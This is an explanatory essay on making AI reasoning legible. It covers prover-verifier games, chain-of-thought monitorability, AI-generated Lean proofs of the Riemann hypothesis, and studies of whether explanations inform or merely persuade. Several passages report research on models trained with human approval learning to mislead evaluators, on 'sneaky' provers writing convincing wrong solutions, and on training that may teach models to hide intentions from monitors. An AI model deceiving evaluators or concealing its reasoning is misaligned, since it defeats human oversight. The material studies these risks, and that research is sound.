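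The critics reran the experiment only with the general reward model and didn't repeat the study with people. They also tested the newer model with the text cut off again. Its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, though the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect on programming.

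Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say they withheld the passage on purpose, because real evaluators have no time to check long documents, and that cutting texts short is common in practice. The point about time fairly describes many evaluators, but the original paper didn't mention the choice and presented its setup as standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when the judge can't tell which answers are true, but only weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

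### Right answers that nobody can follow

Developers can avoid the weaknesses of human judges by rewarding a model only for correct final answers. Wen and colleagues also tested this and found that the resulting model misled people far less often when it was wrong. But this method does not reward clear writing.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The researchers showed 75 people solutions from different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. The readers were slower and less accurate on the later solutions, above all on problems that the model couldn't reliably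 solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

### How the game works

Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games in 2021 for simple yes-or-no questions. Kirchner and colleagues adapted the idea to written solutions. A large model, the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier. In the sneaky role, it tries to write wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Unlike in a debate, the verifier sees one solution at a time and nobody points out its flaws.

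Ideally, the verifier would have two properties. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be its score for a solution *z* to a problem *x*, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), and let π(*x*) be the helpful prover's solution.

- **Completeness:** whenever π(*x*) is correct, *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1. The verifier accepts every correct solution that the trained prover gives.
- **Soundness:** whenever any solution *z* is incorrect, *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0. The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it.

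Soundness here is a property of the verifier, not of an argument. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem, and their definition of soundness covers only provers of the same kind as the helpful one. No real verifier is perfect by either definition, so they looked for high acceptance of correct solutions and low acceptance of wrong ones.

Suppose a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The answer is 42 + 126 = 168. A round of training goes like this:

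1. The verifier studies solutions to other problems, half of them correct and half wrong, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover, in one of its roles, writes several solutions to the library problem, and the verifier scores them.
3. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and calculates a reward. It first subtracts the average score from each solution's score. Any solution below the average loses 1 point. In the helpful role, a solution above the average gains its margin if it is correct and loses its margin if it is wrong. In the sneaky role, the signs are reversed.
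4. The prover adjusts to earn more, and repeats this over many problems until its sneaky solutions score as well as its helpful ones.
5. The new solutions join the verifier's study material, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

Here are the rewards for three solutions with invented scores, which average 2:

| Solution | Score | Margin | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
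|---|---|---|---|---|
| "42 × 3 = 126 today. 42 + 126 = 168." | 4 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| "42 × 3 = 126 today. Answer: 126." | 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Two rambling pages that end in 168 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, the prover learns to leave out the final addition. After training on enough of these solutions, the verifier learns to check whether the last step is there, and the trick stops working.

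The third solution is correct, but in the helpful role it gets the same penalty as the wrong one. When Kirchner and colleagues instead tried a reward that put correctness first, the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. The verifier could then do well by recognising the style, without learning to find mistakes.

They also proved that the game has a stable outcome, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy, exactly when completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that the prover can learn any strategy, so it doesn't show that training real models will reach such an outcome.

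### What the readers could check

The 75 readers also judged the helpful prover's solutions from this training. The readers became faster and more accurate from round to round, unlike when the model was trained on answers alone. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as those the model wrote at the start, after learning from mathematics written by people, and far more of them were correct. Nobody had trained the model on these readers' judgments, so training it to be clear to a small verifier seems to make it clearer to people too, at least for school arithmetic.

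The sneaky solutions also became subtler. In one, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution sets out every step neatly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, not 2.875. It therefore has the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. People found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but this result comes from a pilot with ten readers who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

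The results depended on the verifier's size. A verifier built with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked reasonably well, and larger ones, up to about a sixtieth, gave similar training results and were harder to fool. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes. Both failures could also be due to poor settings, since the researchers didn't tune them separately for each size.

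A more basic weakness is that the game counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the key. The amoxicillin calculation in which two mistakes cancelled out would count as correct, and the verifier would learn to accept it. The readers, by contrast, had instructions to judge the solution itself. Developers could deal with this by labeling individual steps, but that is expensive, and one of the method's attractions is that it doesn't need such labels.

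### The legibility tax and the translator

Training a model to write clear solutions made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' game-trained model at 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correct answers. This loss is the legibility tax. In the example above, it occurred whenever the prover gave up a method that reached 168 because the verifier couldn't follow it.

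Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax was avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model reason however it likes and training another to turn the result into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built such a system:

1. They trained a solver on correct answers alone, then stopped changing it.
2. They trained a translator to read the solver's solution and rewrite it so that a small verifier could check it. The translator lost points if it changed the solver's answer.
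3. In a sneaky role, the translator received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.
4. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the rounds continued as before.

The table shows their results on 1,024 test problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

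The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers, so the rewriting barely reduced accuracy.

The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. The 22.3% comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the game, which used different models from the original. They stopped it in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Their prover also had to write its solution without working the problem out first, whereas the translator started from the solver's finished work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference could be another main cause of the gap. A fairer test would let both systems reason privately before writing.

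It is also unclear whether the translations are easier to check, because no human readers took part. Kim and Lee's evidence is that the texts generally became shorter and better organised, but the library problem, one of their examples, gives some reason for doubt. Before training, the translator wrote five long-winded steps, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds it wrote two neat steps, for 42 books yesterday and 126 today, and then "Answer: 168". The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same two steps and then "Answer: 126 books". The honest translator had left out the addition, the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so readers have to do it themselves. This shows that a shorter text may be harder to check, though one example can't show how common the problem is.

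The models were also small. The solver and translator each had about 7 billion parameters and the verifier had 1.5 billion. The solver got 57% of school arithmetic problems right, far behind current systems. Both studies also needed an answer key for training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will write just as clearly about problems without them, but they tested only one kind of problem. Answer keys are scarce in medical advice and new mathematics, so the method would work there only if that clarity carries over.

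### The same answer for different reasons

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. "Answer-preserving" is a better term, because the translation may not keep the solver's reasoning. Their instructions tell the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and how convincing the text is. A translator that replaces a muddled argument with a cleaner one will tend to get a higher reward. GPT-6 Astra made a similar substitution when it turned a wrong proof about a polynomial into a correct Lean proof.

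If a solver writes that it chose doxycycline because the ward usually prescribes it, a translator with access to the patient's notes could give the patient's penicillin allergy as the reason instead, removing the only sentence that revealed the ward's influence. A hospital should therefore keep the solver's original text as well as the translation. Even an exact translation would only reproduce the solver's own account of its reasoning, which may already be unfaithful.

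A related problem with the original game is that training the chain of thought may teach a model to hide its intentions. Kirchner and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a translator, which leaves the solver's chain of thought alone.

The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the honest translator must then do what the sneaky one does and argue as convincingly as possible for a wrong answer. In their actual training, Kim and Lee rewarded the honest translator only when the solver was right. The reader still relies mainly on the verifier to reject polished arguments for wrong answers.

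### Are chains of thought becoming harder to read?

If nothing constrains how a solver writes, its reasoning may stop making sense to others. A reader commenting on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quotes OpenAI's model o3 as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient private language, since repeating a word would add little, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person. Kirchner and colleagues' arithmetic model fits this suggestion, since its solutions became unintelligible when training rewarded only its answers. It is also the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning can cause the problem, because people read the same model's solutions at several stages of training.

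Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They cut each one off at many points, gave the opening part to a much weaker model, and recorded how often it finished the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to help less (the correlation was −0.39, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). But the four most accurate models ranked 11th, 9th, 1st and 3rd out of 12 for helpfulness. The two that ranked low are OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which write concisely. The two that ranked high, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, write at length and repeat themselves. Developers' choices about style may therefore affect helpfulness more than a model's capability does.

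The small model Phi-3-Mini judged whether chains of thought on competition mathematics were right. On problems that most of the 12 models had got wrong, its F1 score was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.47 for the larger GPT-OSS model's. On graduate science questions, the helpfulness of the reasoning no longer predicted how well Phi-3-Mini could check it, once the researchers controlled for length. The researchers think this is because checking such reasoning requires facts that a weak model doesn't have. A patient reading about drug interactions would face the same limit, however clear the text.

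Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models, so their study can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of them. They also used no human readers. The reward models they tested barely rewarded reasoning that helped a weaker model, which suggests that training with such rewards does little to encourage it.

Readable reasoning can still leave things out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A complete argument in a language the reader doesn't know can score full marks for coverage and zero for legibility. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour, but this doesn't show that the reasoning has become harder to read.

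How much a model's reasoning reveals after training probably depends on what the training rewards. The title of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) refers to the possibility that rewarding checkable answers makes reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes the degradation to rewards that fail to capture what developers want, and lists other possible causes: developers may penalise a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the grade. Even if they grade only the final output, habits the model learns for that output can spread to its reasoning, because the same model writes both. Using a separate model for the final text, as Kim and Lee did, should reduce this spread, though they did not test that.

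## Turning a correct proof into one that people understand

Lean can check a proof that no person could read, so a theorem can be certain before anyone can explain it. The Riemann hypothesis has been the leading example since November 2026.

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are up to *x*, and its error is essentially a sum of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function (an input at which the function equals 0). A zero with real part β contributes a wave that grows like *x*^β. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that β is ½ for every zero that matters here, which would mean that the error never grows much faster than √*x*. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to count primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7.

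### Seventeen million lines and no paper

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Claude. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. The accompanying four-page note didn't contain the proof. Alpöge said he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and didn't want to post an enormous unreadable document. According to Torres, written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

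Checking the code took about a day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that evening that every file compiled and that two independently written kernels accepted the whole proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the proof against all four of Buzzard's questions. Their statement left out the generalized version, but Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran his own checks on all five theorems in the release, including that one, and found no errors.

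On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems, in two editions. The figures below come from Fukui, Rubinstein and Jay's (2026) Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17,374,215 |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 477,000 |
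| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 112,827 |

Jay gives the reduction as 99.56%, comparing all the lines of the original with only the lines of code in the compact edition. Counted the same way, the compact edition is 150 to 200 times shorter than the original. A day later, six kernels had accepted it.

### How much experts can explain

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, sets out the overall argument. It starts from a weighted count of primes, minus the value one would expect:

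*G*(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*

The sum covers the whole numbers *n* up to *y*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. At *y* = 10, the sum is about 9.11 and the expected value is about 7.25, so *G* is about 1.86. The Riemann hypothesis forces *G* to stay within roughly 0.046√*y* of 1.84. The proof has three stages:

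1. Number theory provides an upper bound. Certain combinations of these sums are at most *x*^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds everywhere between *Y* and *Y*^(3/2), for values of *Y* as large as one likes.
2. Analysis rules out any β above ½. Such a zero would contribute a wave that grows too fast, and somewhere in one of those ranges the combination would rise above the bound.
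3. Symmetry rules out any β below ½, because a zero with real part β has a partner with real part 1 − β.

Number theorists understand the last two stages well. The upper bound is the difficult part. It relies on chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √*x* links, or about a thousand when *x* is one million.

Fukui reports that Alpöge set out to adapt Sergei Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous theorem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. If the polynomial has degree 100 and each of these zeros counts five times, the equation has at most 20 solutions. In the new proof, the links in the chain take the place of the repeated zeros.

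So experts can state the strategy, but two expositions of the proof do not derive the bound itself. Rubinstein's working guide, 265 pages long by 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, based on a simplified version of the argument, but she did not derive the necessary arithmetic bound either.

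Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk about the proof. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

Experts had worked through a related AI proof much faster. On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In this weaker version, every β is at most some fixed number below 1, not necessarily ½. If that number were 0.9, for example, the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰, which is roughly 4 × 10⁹⁷, would be around 10⁹⁰, ignoring smaller factors, compared with about 10⁵⁰ under the full hypothesis.

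Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published 13 days after the announcement, reports that Maksym Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists had been working through the proof. They had a head start because the proof relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered. *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, published by Dunn's university, Georgia Tech, also credits other mathematicians' techniques.

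They learned that the proof needed no new concepts, which surprised people in the field, who had long expected to need some. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł concluded that most of the known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker result. Mathematicians can use both findings, which they couldn't have learned from a computer's report that the proof was correct.

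The contrast with Alpöge's proof suggests that people understand a proof sooner when the right experts already know the mathematics it uses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the later proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people know all of that. How closely a person guided the AI seems to matter less. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

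Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, uses the word "digested" for this kind of progress. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put three results from 20 November in order, starting with the most digested. The first two show that idealised fluids can develop a singularity without any outside force:

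| Result | What people could read | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity (Euler equations) | A human-readable proof | Ordinary study by other mathematicians |
| Fluids with viscosity (Navier–Stokes equations) | A paper whose general strategy is clear | A properly written proof |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Only Lean code | Extracting the strategy, then explaining the details |

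All three came with Lean proofs, so the order doesn't reflect how certain they are. The quasi-Riemann proof would probably rank near the top. Alpöge's has since moved up because readers now have an outline and shorter code. Tao also pointed out that mathematicians could ask a human author about this proof.

### One theorem, two proofs

People who understand a proof can usually state its main idea, reuse that idea on other problems, and tell which assumptions the result needs. A correct proof may not help readers do any of these things, as a small example discussed by the philosopher Marc Lange shows.

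If you type the three digits of any row, column or diagonal on a calculator keypad, in either direction, and then type them again in reverse, you get a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, for example, and one diagonal gives 357753. There are 16 such numbers, and all are multiples of 37.

One can prove this by calculating all 16 cases. For example, 123,321 = 37 × 3,333 and 357,753 = 37 × 9,669. The other 14 take a few minutes.

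One can also prove it with an idea. The digits along any line of the keypad are evenly spaced, so they have the form *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*. (If the digits go down, *d* is negative.) The six-digit number is therefore

100,000*a* + 10,000(*a* + *d*) + 1,000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*
= 111,111*a* + 12,210*d*
= 1,221(91*a* + 10*d*),

and 1,221 = 33 × 37.

Lean would accept either proof. After the first, the theorem still looks like 16 coincidences. The second shows that the even spacing of the digits is the assumption that matters and that the keypad is irrelevant. A reader can then apply the idea to other numbers. No line on the keypad gives 246642, but its digits are evenly spaced, so it must be a multiple of 37 too. The number 124421 has uneven spacing, and dividing it by 37 leaves a remainder of 27. The second proof also gives a stronger result than the theorem,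 since every one of these numbers is a multiple of 1,221.

Philosophers have tried to define the difference. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property of the objects in the theorem, so that changing the property changes the result, as happens here with the spacing. Lange emphasises that the second proof treats all the cases alike, which removes the appearance of coincidence. Neither definition has won general acceptance. One difficulty is that explanation also depends on the reader. Someone who has never learned algebra can do the divisions but can't follow the second proof.

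The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that his profession's real product is human understanding. He came to this view partly through his work in the 1970s on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved a series of theorems about them but wrote the proofs in a style that outsiders found intimidating, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. Thurston had assumed that they wanted powerful theorems, but came to think that they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. In his later work he put more effort into giving others the background they needed. A company that releases hundreds of theorems in a day could repeat his mistake on a larger scale.

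Thurston also thought that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come mainly from formal checking. That was a fair description in 1994, but Lean has since made formal checking the strongest available evidence that a proof as long as Alpöge's is correct.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers think that Thurston's point should determine what counts as a proof at all. The argument of De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, runs roughly like this:

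1. Mathematicians value proof because it gives a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. In principle, a person can go through the proof alone.
2. A proof can do this only if people can grasp its ideas and share them.
3. People can't yet do that with the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
4. So it doesn't do what a proof is supposed to do.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that human proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs can reduce error. But they think the flood of machine-written formal proofs gives mathematicians a reason to reconsider what they want from a proof.

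The second step is the weak point because anyone can rerun Lean's checks without understanding the proof. According to Jay, an ordinary machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact edition in one or two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Lean's library.

Ordinary mathematics doesn't always meet the proposed standard either. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read it all. Specialists may be able to understand each article, but hardly anyone could check the whole proof alone.

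Mathematicians who put certainty first can also point to problems found in proofs after they were made public. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that an important lemma in one of his own papers was wrong. He concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's difficult technical arguments in detail, and he devoted his last years to making mathematics checkable by machine.

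Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Fukui recounts that the referees were reportedly only 99% certain of Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture after years of work on it, and the formal proof removed the remaining doubt.

For many uses of a theorem, it's also enough to know that it's true. Building on work by Gary Miller, Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, any number *n* that isn't prime fails a quick test for some base no larger than 2(ln *n*)². For a 617-digit number like RSA-2048, a computer would have to try about four million bases at most. Computers have other fast ways to test for primes, but this guarantee no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and people can use it without understanding theta lifts.

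Calling the result an empty triumph therefore goes too far, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that it doesn't yet provide understanding. Mathematicians can use the theorem knowing only that it is true, but they have to understand the method to use it on another problem.

Fukui expects understanding to come after certification, and describes the work of understanding as the real scholarship left for people. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is a precedent. He posted it in three preprints in 2002 and 2003 but never submitted them to a journal, and other teams wrote the long accounts that filled in his arguments.

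But nothing guarantees that an explanation will follow. According to a September 2026 post on Computational Complexity, a blog about theoretical computer science, mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way. If authors get credit once a computer has certified their proof, they have less reason to do the harder work of explaining it. That may not matter much for the Riemann hypothesis, which plenty of people want to understand, but it could leave hundreds of less famous theorems unexplained.

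### Making the proof shorter

An obvious first step in making a long proof easier to understand is to shorten it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility is its size relative to a library of ideas that readers already share. In the keypad example, a reader who knows algebra can replace 16 divisions with one calculation.

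Letovsky wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1980s on getting computers to understand programs. His system looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each with a reference to a library. The same approach can shorten a proof by citing known mathematics instead of spelling it out, and by defining a recurring pattern once and referring back to it. An AI that never introduces the right definitions may write the same argument again and again.

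The first attempt to shorten Alpöge's code was rh-trim, a volunteer project to map and reduce it. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof, while the rest built the tools it needed, including established theories that Lean's library lacked. The volunteers then tried to delete everything that the final theorems didn't use. This would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Deletion can't remove a repeated argument if every copy is in use. Sernau's team achieved the large reduction by rewriting the proof instead.

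Jay roughly estimates that the compact edition would take fewer than 1,300 pages at the original's ratio of code to written pages. It may be longer, since code written to be as short as possible probably needs more explanation per line. Still, some specialists would read a 1,300-page edition, while nobody will read 250,000 pages.

The two editions also show that size is a limited measure. Sernau's team made the readable edition about four times as long as the compact one, with more documentation and a clearer structure. Letovsky acknowledges that there may be other criteria, and that a comprehensible proof isn't necessarily insightful.

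Like an answer-preserving translation, Sernau's version may reach the same five theorems as Alpöge's original by a different argument. This is harmless if the reader wants to learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and matters only if they want to know what was in the original.

### Isolating the hard step

A reader can make progress on a long proof by learning which parts depend on which and where the difficulty lies. The atlas shows this for the Riemann proof with a map of 14 components, connected to 107 definitions and theorems in the Lean code. It also cuts the proof in two places, and Lean has checked everything after each cut with the difficult bound as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore assume the bound and study the rest with confidence.

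Rubinstein's guide explains the difficult part in more detail. He wrote its thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, so a specialist could try to prove one of them without knowing the rest of the proof. He also worked through the simplest case in full and listed the published results that the Lean code uses.

Isolating lemmas can reveal gaps in a proof as well as its difficult steps. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer suspected a hidden mistake and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. With AI agents doing most of the typing, he got as far as the last step. When he had to state that step as a separate claim, he saw that his paper contained no proof of it.

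A dependency map can be accurate without explaining anything. For the keypad theorem, a map of the first proof would show the 16 divisions that lead to the conclusion, but not the even spacing. The atlas is more useful because its makers added three short paragraphs on what the main parts accomplish. Someone or something had to interpret the code to write those paragraphs.

### Questioning the model

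AI can do some of this interpreting. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The first version, dated one day after the release, had 164 pages. AI agents have also produced a unit-by-unit reading of the compact edition, though Fukui wrote that no human had yet refereed it.

A mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true doesn't need to know how Claude found the proof, so faithfulness matters less here than for medical advice. But as with the written Navier–Stokes proof, the Lean certificate doesn't cover a model's description of the code, and a smooth summary may skip the step a reader needs.

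A reader can guard against this by asking for things that are easy to check. She can have the model match each important claim to a lemma in the Lean code. She can also ask which assumptions the claim needs and what goes wrong without each one. For the keypad theorem, a good answer would be that uneven spacing breaks it, with 124421 as an example anyone can test.

Reusing a proof's arguments on another problem is a more demanding test of understanding. *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed such a test in October, as an example of using AI to enhance human understanding of mathematics rather than replace it. The challenge concerned a group of arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, a kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Tao had posted a sketch of such a proof the day before. Participants were asked to explore these arguments through an older, related problem,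 whether a tenth number belongs on a list of nine that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. Mathematicians had proved by the 1960s that there is no tenth. Because the answer is known, people can try the new arguments on this problem and see how strong a result each one gives.

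## Measuring whether an explanation helps people or only persuades them

Trying an argument on a new problem, as in Tao's challenge, tests whether people have understood it. Researchers who study explanations have often settled for easier measures, such as asking people whether an explanation was clear or whether they trust the system. The replies don't show whether the explanation improved anyone's decisions. A doctor may find the case for doxycycline clear and convincing even when the drug is wrong for her patient.

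### Why ratings are not enough

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people eight hard science and mathematics problems each, along with AI answers, half of which were right. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Four of the five groups also saw some kind of explanation and said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

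After one model answered, a second model wrote an argument for the answer. People who saw this argument called it helpful 83% of the time. Another group saw the reasoning text that the first model had written before answering, and called it helpful 56.5% of the time. When people in that group found the text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

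Ratings can also change while behaviour stays the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in a language model's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. People said they trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly.

### Agreement and error recovery

A better test counts what people do when the AI is right and what they do when it is wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two measures:

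- **Agreement:** of the cases where the AI is right, the share in which the person chooses its answer.
- **Error recovery:** of the cases where the AI is wrong, the share in which the person still chooses the right answer. Rejecting the AI's answer isn't enough. A doctor who turns down doxycycline and picks another unsuitable drug hasn't recovered.

If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and *A* and *R* stand for agreement and error recovery, then people's accuracy is

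*pA* + (1 − *p*)*R*.

Someone who always follows the AI has 100% agreement, zero error recovery, and the same accuracy as the AI. An explanation that only persuades moves people closer to this by raising agreement and lowering error recovery, much as training models on approval led evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They chose ten questions of which ChatGPT-5 had got six right and four wrong, and gave them to 80 science and engineering students in four groups:

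| What people saw | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| The answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| The answer and a human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| The answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

People who saw the AI's explanation were right 72.5% of the time (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5), compared with 48.5% (0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5) for people who saw only its answer. The explanation raised accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which persuasion alone would not do. The group that saw the explanation was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but it still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

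The trust ratings put the AI's explanation first too, but they also put the probabilities above the expert's explanation, although people with the probabilities got fewer questions right. (The differences in trust were small enough to be chance.)

Each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the error recovery figures amount to 38 recoveries out of 80 with the AI's explanation and 22 out of 80 with the bare answer. Everyone answered the same ten questions, so one unusually good explanation could have noticeably changed the results. The paper gives the same test statistic, 22.30, for accuracy and error recovery, and one may be a copying mistake. Because no group worked without the AI, the experiment can't show whether the bare answer helped or misled people.

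### Why verbal logic might differ

The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation.

| | Alone | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
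| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but did not improve their accuracy. Only the answer made them more accurate, and it did not raise their confidence. A second experiment divided 100 students into five groups. Those who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of its right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of wrong answers, although the differences in recovery between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

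Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. An explanation of a logic question is in words, like the question itself, while a reader of a puzzle explanation has to translate the words back into shapes. Another likely reason is that LSAT questions are self-contained. If the AI claims that the passage rules out option B, the reader can check the passage, so she has a fair chance of finding the mistake in an argument for a wrong answer.

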